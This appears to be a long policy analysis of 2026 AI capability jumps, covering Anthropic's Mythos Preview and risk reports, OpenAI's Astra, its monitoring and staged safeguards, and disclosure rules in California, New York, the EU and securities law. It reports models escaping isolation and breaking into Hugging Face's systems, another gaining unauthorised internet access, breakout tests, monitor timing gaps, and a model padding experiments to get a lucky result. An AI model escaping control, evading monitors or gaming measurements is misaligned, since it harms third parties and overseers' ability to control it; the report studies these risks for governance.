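| Anthropic | ln 2 ÷ ln 40 ≈ 0.19 | about 1.3 times as fast | about 40 times |
| Redwood Research | ln 1.75 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 0.40 | 1.75 times as fast | about 5.6 times |

Anthropic's estimate implies that a rise in productivity from four times to six would make little difference to the rate of progress, while Redwood's implies that it would be enough to double that rate. Redwood thinks it very unlikely that AI had made the work four times as fast, so it isn't arguing that Anthropic was already near the threshold. But if Redwood is right about how strongly progress responds to productivity, Anthropic has much less room before the threshold than it believes.

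### Ratings without good tests

Anthropic's evidence on automated research was already weak before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the catastrophic risk from such research as "very low" and described Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, as far from able to automate the work fully. METR reviewed that part of the report with access to some unpublished material and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the rating.

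Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had treated one missing answer as a negative answer. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. In an updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR dropped its complaint about how Anthropic had presented the evidence but still found the support inadequate.

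METR agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Even a correct rating offers little reassurance if the evidence behind it is weak, because a company using the same survey might have reached the same rating after a jump in capability.

By April, Anthropic had accepted that another source of evidence, a set of research tasks, no longer showed that its models were below the danger level. It had given the tasks to earlier models on the theory that a model that failed them could not speed research up much. But on a task that rewards faster training of a language model, Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up, above the fourfold threshold that Anthropic had set for four to eight hours of expert work.

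Anthropic relied mainly on what staff had seen in their daily work. Its Responsible Scaling Officer judged that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. In one of the failures Anthropic cited, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, to try to get a better speed measurement by chance.

Anthropic also surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 per cent chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Even if the 18 were a random sample, one "yes" would be compatible with up to about 27 per cent of the wider group holding that view. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, but with "less confidence than for any prior model".

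### How far ahead was Mythos Preview?

Outside analysts had better data on cybersecurity. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguished two skills that people often confuse, finding a flaw in software and writing code to exploit it. Epoch built a version of its index from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

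The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In April, twenty-one organisations that used Mythos Preview recorded 142 per cent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, and in May they recorded 262 per cent more. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much use. In curl, a heavily checked open-source program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

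*How good is Mythos?*, a May post on the blog Point Estimate, argues for a smaller jump. It pools public cybersecurity results and estimates that Mythos Preview was less than a month ahead of the trend and roughly level with GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's later analysis is more convincing on exploits. The post's strongest evidence was CyberGym, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8, but Epoch considers that benchmark essentially saturated. Newer and harder benchmarks showed a large gap. Some early comparisons also used a weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

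The case for a smaller jump is stronger on general ability. Anthropic's index put Mythos Preview five to seven months ahead of a trend based only on the company's own models. The post estimated the model's score on Epoch's public index, which includes other companies' models, and found a lead of only one or two months. The uncertainty range was from one month behind the trend to more than four months ahead.

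Both results could be right, because Anthropic's models may have jumped above their own trend while the best models in the industry moved only slightly above theirs. Anthropic's safety buffer depends on the comparison with its own trend, because the company sets its tests by its own pace. A hospital worried about the best hacking tools that attackers can get would care more about the industry comparison.

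Inconsistent dates and contaminated tests could also exaggerate the jump. *How good is Mythos?* dates other models from their public release but Mythos Preview from its announcement, when it was not yet generally available. A general release two months later would have erased a two-month lead. The model scored 93.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, although OpenAI had found at least 16.4 per cent of the problems to be faulty. A model could pass many of those only by luck, by cheating or by having seen the answers in training. Anthropic denies that memorisation was a primary explanation for the improvement.

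### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, reports that the rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with noticeably less confidence because the best task-based tests had saturated. The table in February's report, however, had put it at "very low". According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic now believed that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

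The report also covered an unreleased model, Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic describes it as a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks, but a smaller step than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

That step looks quite different on two of Anthropic's measures. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the thezvi blog, that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the index, or about a month of progress. On CoBench, a newer test, models have to find the cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, compared with 54.8 for Mythos Preview and 50.3 for its successor, Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85 per cent could fully replace its research staff.

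Zvi suspects that the index understates Model 2, because Anthropic may have built it for internal work and not given it a full range of general skills. CoBench may overstate Model 2, because Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably. This lowers Mythos Preview's score more than that of a model with different strengths.

Anthropic treats a doubled pace of progress as a possible early warning of the much larger acceleration it fears, in which AI systems doing AI research would multiply effective compute by between a thousand and ten billion within a year. At the normal rate of ninefold growth a year, that much progress would take between about 3 and 10.5 years. Even the top of this range is only 9.5 years ahead of the trend, just below the ten years at which AI Impacts starts to report a jump.

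Two other ratings changed in August for reasons other than a measured jump in capability. Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. It also restated February's rating for known chemical and biological weapons as "low" instead of "very low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the chats ran without the filters over eleven months. February's report had counted such filters among the safeguards, so the residual risk had been higher than Anthropic thought, even though the models were no more capable.

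Risk ratings are an unreliable measure of jumps in capability. A rating can rise because a company finds a flaw in its safeguards, or stay the same after a real jump because the company has strengthened its safeguards.

Later measurements do not suggest that the steepest slope continued. Anthropic was still tracking the index in July, in its system card for Claude Opus 5. By Zvi's account of the August report, Opus was on the extrapolated trend line and Mythos was several months ahead of it. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model's ability to speed up the company's research was "in line with current trends", and METR's tests were consistent with this. But a current trend may already include help from AI, whereas the policy's baseline is the fastest progress without much AI help.

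### Improbable or merely unexpected

Whether a gain looks like a jump depends on what people expected. Forecasters who have the trend right should overestimate progress about as often as they underestimate it. If they nearly always underestimate it, they probably have the trend wrong.

A run of such misses isn't conclusive, though, because forecasts of different things aren't independent. A general speed-up could push mathematics, programming and revenue above expectations together, so a single improbable event could still explain the misses.

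If a jump in capability was truly improbable, the company can leave the estimated probability of another in its risk register roughly where it was. But if the company had the wrong trend, its estimate was too low, and similar surprises will probably continue until it corrects the trend.

A forecaster can misread a trend in combined revenue. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. Yet OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the total's growth rate increases even if neither company's does.

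Suppose one company earns $1 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns $100 million and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows about 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. A forecaster who extended the first year's rate would predict about $75 billion after three years, but actual revenue would be about $143 billion. The gap would look like a sudden acceleration, although neither company's growth rate had changed.

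## What Anthropic and OpenAI did when jumps came in 2026

A developer whose new model is far ahead of the trend has to decide who may use it, usually with little time. Anthropic faced that decision in February 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI in August with Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra. Both models were much better at hacking than their predecessors. Both companies held their models back, although only OpenAI's safety policy had a threshold for hacking ability.

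### Mythos Preview, February to June

When Anthropic published its first risk report in February, under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it was already training Mythos Preview, a model stronger than any the report covered. Early signs from the training worried Anthropic enough that it spent 24 hours reviewing the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Anthropic had never held such a review before, and wanted some assurance that the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems. Mythos Preview passed, and staff began using it on 24 February.

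A one-day review can easily miss rare failures. If a model did something seriously wrong once in 10,000 tasks, reviewers who watched 1,000 tasks would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Anthropic later described a few problematic actions by early internal versions of the model. It also found some faults in its safety processes only after staff had started using the model, and discovered late in testing that it had been at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities.

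In the cybersecurity tests, Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's maintainers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Epoch AI later estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it offered access to organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used it only for cybersecurity.

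The policy had not required any of this, and Anthropic says in a footnote that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Cybersecurity wasn't one of the policy's thresholds, and Anthropic assessed it in a separate part of the system card. For the dangers that the policy did list, Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk was low or very low. It thought that the risk from new chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. Anthropic could therefore have put Mythos Preview on general sale without breaking the policy.

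The policy did require Anthropic to update the analysis in its February report, because the new model was significantly more capable. Anthropic did this in the system card and in a separate assessment of misalignment risk, which it rated "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also kept the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, as it had for earlier models with similar abilities. The system card came out 42 days after staff began using the model.

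On 9 June, nine weeks after the April announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), safeguards on the model sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had said in April that its experience with Mythos Preview would inform such safeguards. But its policy set no threshold for hacking, so the safeguards had no published standard to meet.

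Nobody could have predicted Anthropic's April decision from the policy alone, and the opposite decision would not have broken any promise in it.

### What OpenAI had promised for a Critical model

OpenAI's 2025 framework sets two thresholds in each category it tracks. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, and an appendix gives examples of what might be enough. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

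OpenAI had not worked out what those safeguards would be, and it had promised to "halt further development" in cybersecurity until it did. If the wholesaler wrote its register this way, the control for a cold store that warms up would change from "contract for refrigerated lorries within four hours" to "accept no more deliveries until we have decided what to do". This control is crude, but it makes the company bear the consequences of being unprepared.

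OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it had no Critical models and expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. When the framework came out, ailabwatch noted that OpenAI still hadn't worked out how to respond to Critical abilities, and said the Critical threshold for cybersecurity sounded extremely high. Astra reached that threshold less than 17 months later, before OpenAI had published the update.

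### Astra, July to December

The table compares OpenAI's actions with what it had written in the 2025 framework.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Specified in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| July | Paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, after the breach at Hugging Face | No |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical ability; paused Astra work that fell short of new security controls | The threshold and the need for extra safeguards, yes; the controls themselves, no |
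| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, with its largest planned run still on hold; said it would revise the framework | The pause, no; the revision was due before any model reached Critical |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run under new safety and security requirements | No |
| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards sufficient for release | The two judgements, yes; a standard for the safeguards, no |
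| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one gained limited internet access | A review of failing safeguards, yes; the pause, no |
| 18 November | Described safeguards for research, internal use and release | No |

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of some models with reduced safeguards when the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to target the company, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that monitoring was lacking because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Such an underestimate undermines both the safety rating and the precautions staff take during the tests.

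Astra was not involved in the breach. In early August, a few days of tests showed large gains in its programming and hacking abilities. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and it announced this the next day. The framework called for additional safeguards on any model forecast to reach that level but did not list them. OpenAI chose isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, stronger protection for the model's weights, and monitoring of all Astra's tool use.

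Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. A few days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested it might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April for much the same reason, but it had limited who could use a finished model, while OpenAI also slowed Astra's development.

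OpenAI's September post, *Path to Astra*, linked the two-week pause in reinforcement learning to the Hugging Face breach, after which the company needed time to secure its training systems. The Critical threshold, which OpenAI reported in the same statement as the pause, instead led it to apply its strictest security rules to work on Astra. On 18 August, a significant number of training and research jobs were still waiting to meet those rules. OpenAI also had to monitor Astra whenever the model used tools, including outside training and tests.

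This monitoring uses detectors that inspect a model's internal activity for every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. If the two periods ran one after the other, a model could keep working for an hour after the concern was flagged.

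OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it. If the monitored models run on 1,000 chips, monitoring needs about 200 more, however many other chips the company has. The estimate also excludes the cost of the delays, which OpenAI described as great but did not quantify.

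### Confirmed and cleared on the same day

By 1 September, OpenAI had better evidence of what Astra could do. The model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and used two zero-days during the test. In work led by experts, Astra built an attack that could run commands on a computer once its browser opened a particular file. It also found a way to give an ordinary user's account full control of a well-protected operating system.

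In the same post, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests for help with hacking, up from 59 per cent for Sol. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would still have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also uses classifiers and applies stricter rules to accounts that look risky.

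The company also tested whether Astra would break out on its own initiative, as the models in the Hugging Face incident had done. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of tests. Astra never did, though its true rate could still be above zero.

Under OpenAI's framework, staff are supposed to set an effectiveness threshold for each safeguard. In the September post, the company published Astra's refusal rate but not the minimum rate for release. Outsiders could see that the safeguards had improved, but not how close they had come to missing the threshold.

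OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, much as Anthropic had with Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that a small group of testers would get them first, and that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, less than four weeks after the first public warning.

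### Safeguards by stage

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company's new monitoring caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Isolation had failed again, two months after OpenAI began strengthening it. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September and resumed on 1 October. During the pause, it published its proposal for safety documents in frontier training.

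On 18 November, the company described a system with three stages, in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. EconoTimes reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next:

- During research, models train without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's own models try to break out of the isolated environments. If a model does reach the internet, the system pauses its work automatically.
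- Before employees can use a model with the internet and company systems, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions.
- Before public release, the company runs more tests and examines the alerts from internal use. Outside organisations test the most capable models and their protections against misuse.

OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Its frontier research models also stop producing output if the control system becomes unavailable. These measures are much more specific than anything the 2025 framework had for a Critical model. OpenAI also said it had held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

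The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, added outside evidence on 1 December. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), it reports that both models took over its hardest simulated company network, without help, in every run they completed. The institute had strengthened the network's defences and not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. As recently as April, the institute had reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to beat a small, weakly defended test network.

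The test was easier for the models in some ways, because nobody was actively defending the network and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The institute still considers the result support for OpenAI's Critical rating of both models. The institute had switched off the safeguards, so the result is evidence of the models' capabilities, not of how well OpenAI's safeguards work.

### Did the framework work?

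OpenAI had defined the Critical threshold long before it built Astra. When tests suggested that Astra might have crossed it, the company said so within a day and accepted a delay and a large expense before it had proof. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes chief executive Sam Altman as saying "we always said we would take action" if abilities outpaced safety. In the same month, Anthropic said that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its August risk report. The comparison is loose because the companies' models were different, but it is consistent with the idea that a company is more likely to slow down when it has a written threshold that requires a halt.

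The Astra case can't show how much of OpenAI's caution came from its framework. OpenAI had already paused some of its training because of the Hugging Face breach, and a company whose models had just broken into another firm would probably be careful with a stronger model whatever its policy said. Anthropic had no threshold for hacking when it restricted Mythos Preview, so a company can take costly action because its staff are alarmed.

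It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The framework required a halt, but on 7 August OpenAI paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new controls. This is consistent with the rule if "cannot rule out" doesn't count as reaching the threshold, or if the new controls were the missing standards. OpenAI later confirmed the rating and approved the safeguards in the same announcement, so the public could not identify any day when the halt definitely applied.

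Critics are largely right that OpenAI designed its response after the event. It announced the revision of its framework eleven days after saying that a model might have reached Critical. It set many of its isolation and monitoring rules only after models had escaped, and it published the staged system in November, more than two months after clearing Astra for release. The framework alerted OpenAI to the danger but included almost no instructions for what to do next, other than to stop.

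Google's framework explicitly allows the company to wait until a model reaches a critical level before determining mitigations. A reasonable argument for waiting is that safeguards designed for an imagined model may not suit the real one, and OpenAI could hardly have written its November rules in 2023. The disadvantage is that the dangerous model already exists while staff decide how to contain it, although a halt limits that danger if the company really stops.

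OpenAI took only 25 days to get from its first warning to safeguards it considered sufficient, partly because it could build on existing protections. In February, it had released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity, and it had strengthened its protections with each launch since. The company had a similar advantage in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold for biology and the framework already described the safeguards for that level. If a model jumped straight past High in a field where OpenAI had no such protections, the same work could take much longer, which would prolong the halt and increase its cost.

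Competition could make a long halt hard to sustain. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports that Anthropic dropped its own pause pledge in February because it thought the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while its rivals raced ahead. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

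OpenAI is now rewriting the document that contains its promise to halt. If the new version replaces that promise with a detailed list of safeguards, the company will be better prepared for another model like Astra. But it will lose a commitment that also applied when it had no idea what safeguards a model would need.

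## What the law and investors require developers to disclose

OpenAI can rewrite its promise to halt because it made that promise in a voluntary document. Developers must make other disclosures, either under the AI laws of California, New York and the European Union or under US securities law.

### The harm that counts in California and New York

California enacted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In the full text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" must meet all of these conditions:

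- The risk is "foreseeable and material".
- The model would materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
- The harm comes from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft.

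The definition has no minimum probability. In ordinary legal use, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position could have anticipated that kind of harm, even if it was unlikely. An event can therefore be foreseeable even if nobody listed it, as Hallett found with the coronavirus pandemic. The law doesn't cover a danger that no reasonable person could have imagined. "Material" is less clear, and a developer could argue that a one-in-a-million risk isn't material.

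The model that wrecks a bank easily meets the severity requirement, but it probably fails the last condition. As long as a person directs its trades, it isn't helping with a weapon, escaping control or acting without oversight.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The first version set the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An earlier draft of California's bill also used 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Both states later lowered the number to 50, which extends the laws to smaller disasters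 of the kinds already listed without adding new kinds.

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also rules out treating a fall in share value as property damage, so part of the cost of a bank failure wouldn't count.

Neither state tells developers where to set their thresholds or requires them to look for risks outside the definition. A large developer must write and follow its own framework, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days. This gives it a reason to keep the framework vague, since vague commitments are harder to violate.

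In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit would probably matter more than the fine.

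### Incidents and near misses

Both states require developers to report a "critical safety incident". The definition mostly covers harm that has already happened, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model's weights or the developer loses control of the model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no harm has resulted, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to produce it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

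The definition excludes many near misses. Based on public information, the breach at Hugging Face injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI would have had to report it under these rules only if the models' behaviour met the conditions for deception.

A capability jump isn't an incident under California's rules either, so those rules didn't require OpenAI to announce in August that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. The state's emergency office would normally learn of a jump from the summaries that large developers must send it on the risks of using their models internally. These are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule, so the office could learn of a jump almost three months late. The public can't see these summaries, although developers must publish an assessment when they release a new frontier model.

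California's office must publish anonymised information about incidents every year from 2027, and New York's from 2028. In time, these reports could give risk analysts some of the historical record they lack. But an annual report with no incidents would be weak evidence of safety, because it would leave out most near misses.

### Europe's wider search

The EU's AI Act uses the broader term "systemic risk". It covers risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models that could significantly affect the European market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

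Developers can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice of July 2025. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also list other risks their model could pose and work out which are systemic, partly by considering whether a risk could materialise too quickly for safeguards to keep up.

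The bank-wrecking model would fit this definition. A signatory might still overlook that danger, but it would have a duty to look for dangers of that kind that California and New York law don't impose.

The Code also asks signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. If a company develops such a model a year earlier than it estimated, it will have written evidence that it misjudged the trend.

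| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Same | Significant impact on the EU market; no figure |
| "Foreseeable" | Limits the definition | Limits the definition | One of several routes into the definition |
| Duty to look for unlisted risks | No | No | Yes |
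| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

### OpenAI's framework for regulators

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, as its official framework under California's law and as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code.

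In this document, severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. Under the Preparedness Framework, a danger must be able to kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A cyberattack that did $20 billion in damage would reach twenty times the first dollar threshold but at most a tenth of the second. OpenAI says the framework may define catastrophic risk differently because it sets out the company's own approach, which can go beyond the law.

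OpenAI's figure of 50 deaths is slightly higher than California's because the state also counts serious injuries. An attack that killed ten people and seriously injured 200 would meet the state's figure but not OpenAI's. It could still count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition, since the company gives its figures as examples rather than as a minimum.

OpenAI uses a lower threshold for harm, but its four risk categories are the same four that the EU's Code requires, although it describes "structured processes" for identifying risks. For harmful manipulation, it calls its approach exploratory and relies mainly on monitoring after release.

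OpenAI also says it estimates the probability of harm, as well as its severity, for every category except manipulation. Probability estimates are rare in developers' policies. But OpenAI's risk tiers describe only what a model can do, so outsiders can't tell whether the company thinks a given catastrophe has a one-in-a-hundred or a one-in-a-million chance of happening.

When OpenAI accepts the remaining risk from a model, it records its reasons and any reasonably foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might stop holding. This could help staff catch surprises. For example, they could write that a model is safe only while no user can make it complete a certain kind of attack, and then watch for the first user who does. The passage describing this practice does not commit OpenAI to publishing the conditions.

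The framework OpenAI wrote to comply with California law is less useful for a sudden jump in capability inside the company. It covers released models, and internal models only "in some cases", where they might get around oversight. The promise to halt, which mattered for Astra before its release, is in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework. California can penalise a misleading statement about either document, but its rule that a company must comply with its own framework applies most clearly to the one written for California law.

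### Ninety-three pages of risk factors

Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share sales. It published the prospectus on 26 October. OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December. It could still have submitted a confidential draft, since Anthropic's was not public for almost five months.

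Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages on Anthropic's business and finances. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, used 38 pages for its risk factors. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic wrote 69,800 words on risk, compared with the 15,600 Meta wrote when it went public.

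In securities law, a risk factor is a warning about something material that makes the shares speculative or risky. Under the SEC's rule, as amended in 2020, a company must explain how each risk affects it and group related risks under headings. It doesn't have to estimate probabilities, rank the risks or say what would make it act. If the wholesaler sold shares, it could write, "We depend on a single compressor. If it fails, we could lose stock, which could adversely affect our business." An investor would learn what could happen and why, but not the one-in-ten chance, the £400,000 loss or the date of the next review.

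In one risk factor, Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Outsiders can normally use the price of insurance to estimate roughly how likely a loss is, but they can't do that if nobody will sell the cover.

Shareholders would bear only part of the cost of a large enough catastrophe. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. If a catastrophe cost $300 billion and the company paid out all of that money, $169 billion would remain unpaid. Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so a $300 billion disaster and a $3 trillion one could be equally bad for them. Like the top impact band in the British register, a prospectus therefore doesn't distinguish very large disasters from even larger ones.

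### Rapid progress in the prospectus and the risk report

Anthropic describes rapid capability growth in both its prospectus and its August risk report, but for different readers.

| | Prospectus, October 2026 | Risk report, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Models improve faster than Anthropic can build safeguards | AI dramatically speeds up AI research |
| Harm considered | Safety incidents, regulation and lost reputation that hurt the business | Global catastrophe |
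| Likelihood | "Could" | Catastrophic risk "low", with less confidence than before |
| Trigger | None | A doubled rate of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for much of it |

The risk report is more useful for telling whether a jump is under way, because it includes a rating, a threshold and some measurements. But in the prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". That would undermine the measurements, so a low rating in the next risk report would mean little.

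Investors could also lose money if progress is too slow. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reports the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Investors are therefore paying in large part for the same acceleration that Anthropic treats as a danger in the risk report. Mills also sees a conflict between staying ahead of competitors and having time to build safety measures.

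Anthropic was more direct in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which no law required it to publish. It wrote that "AI capabilities are going to improve rapidly over the coming months" and urged governments to keep pace. An investor who read only the prospectus might think rapid progress is a remote possibility, although Anthropic expects it.

### Does liability make a company more candid?

Mills calls Anthropic's prospectus "unusually candid". Anthropic has good legal reason to be candid, because the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over a material false statement or omission in the filing, and the company can be liable even for an honest mistake. California is more lenient about safety documents and exempts false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

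Describing a risk as hypothetical can mislead investors if the event has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue such a claim against Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had not told them about a security flaw it had found in its Google+ social network. A company's lawyers therefore have a strong reason to mention past failures. Anthropic states that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It also discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, although it had already made those cases public.

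The same liability encourages long lists of risks. If leaving out a remote risk creates a one-in-10,000 chance of losing a $1 billion lawsuit, the expected cost of the omission is $100,000, far more than the cost of adding a paragraph. A prospectus is therefore more likely than most registers to include rare events, but its warnings contain little information because nearly every company would include them.

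Suppose investors think there is a 10 per cent chance that a company has a serious problem. If 95 per cent of companies with the problem would print a warning about it, and 90 per cent of companies without it would too, the warning should raise the investors' estimate only to about 10.5 per cent. An admission that something has already gone wrong is stronger evidence. If half the companies with the problem would make the admission, but only 1 per cent of those without it would, the admission should raise the estimate from 10 per cent to about 85 per cent.

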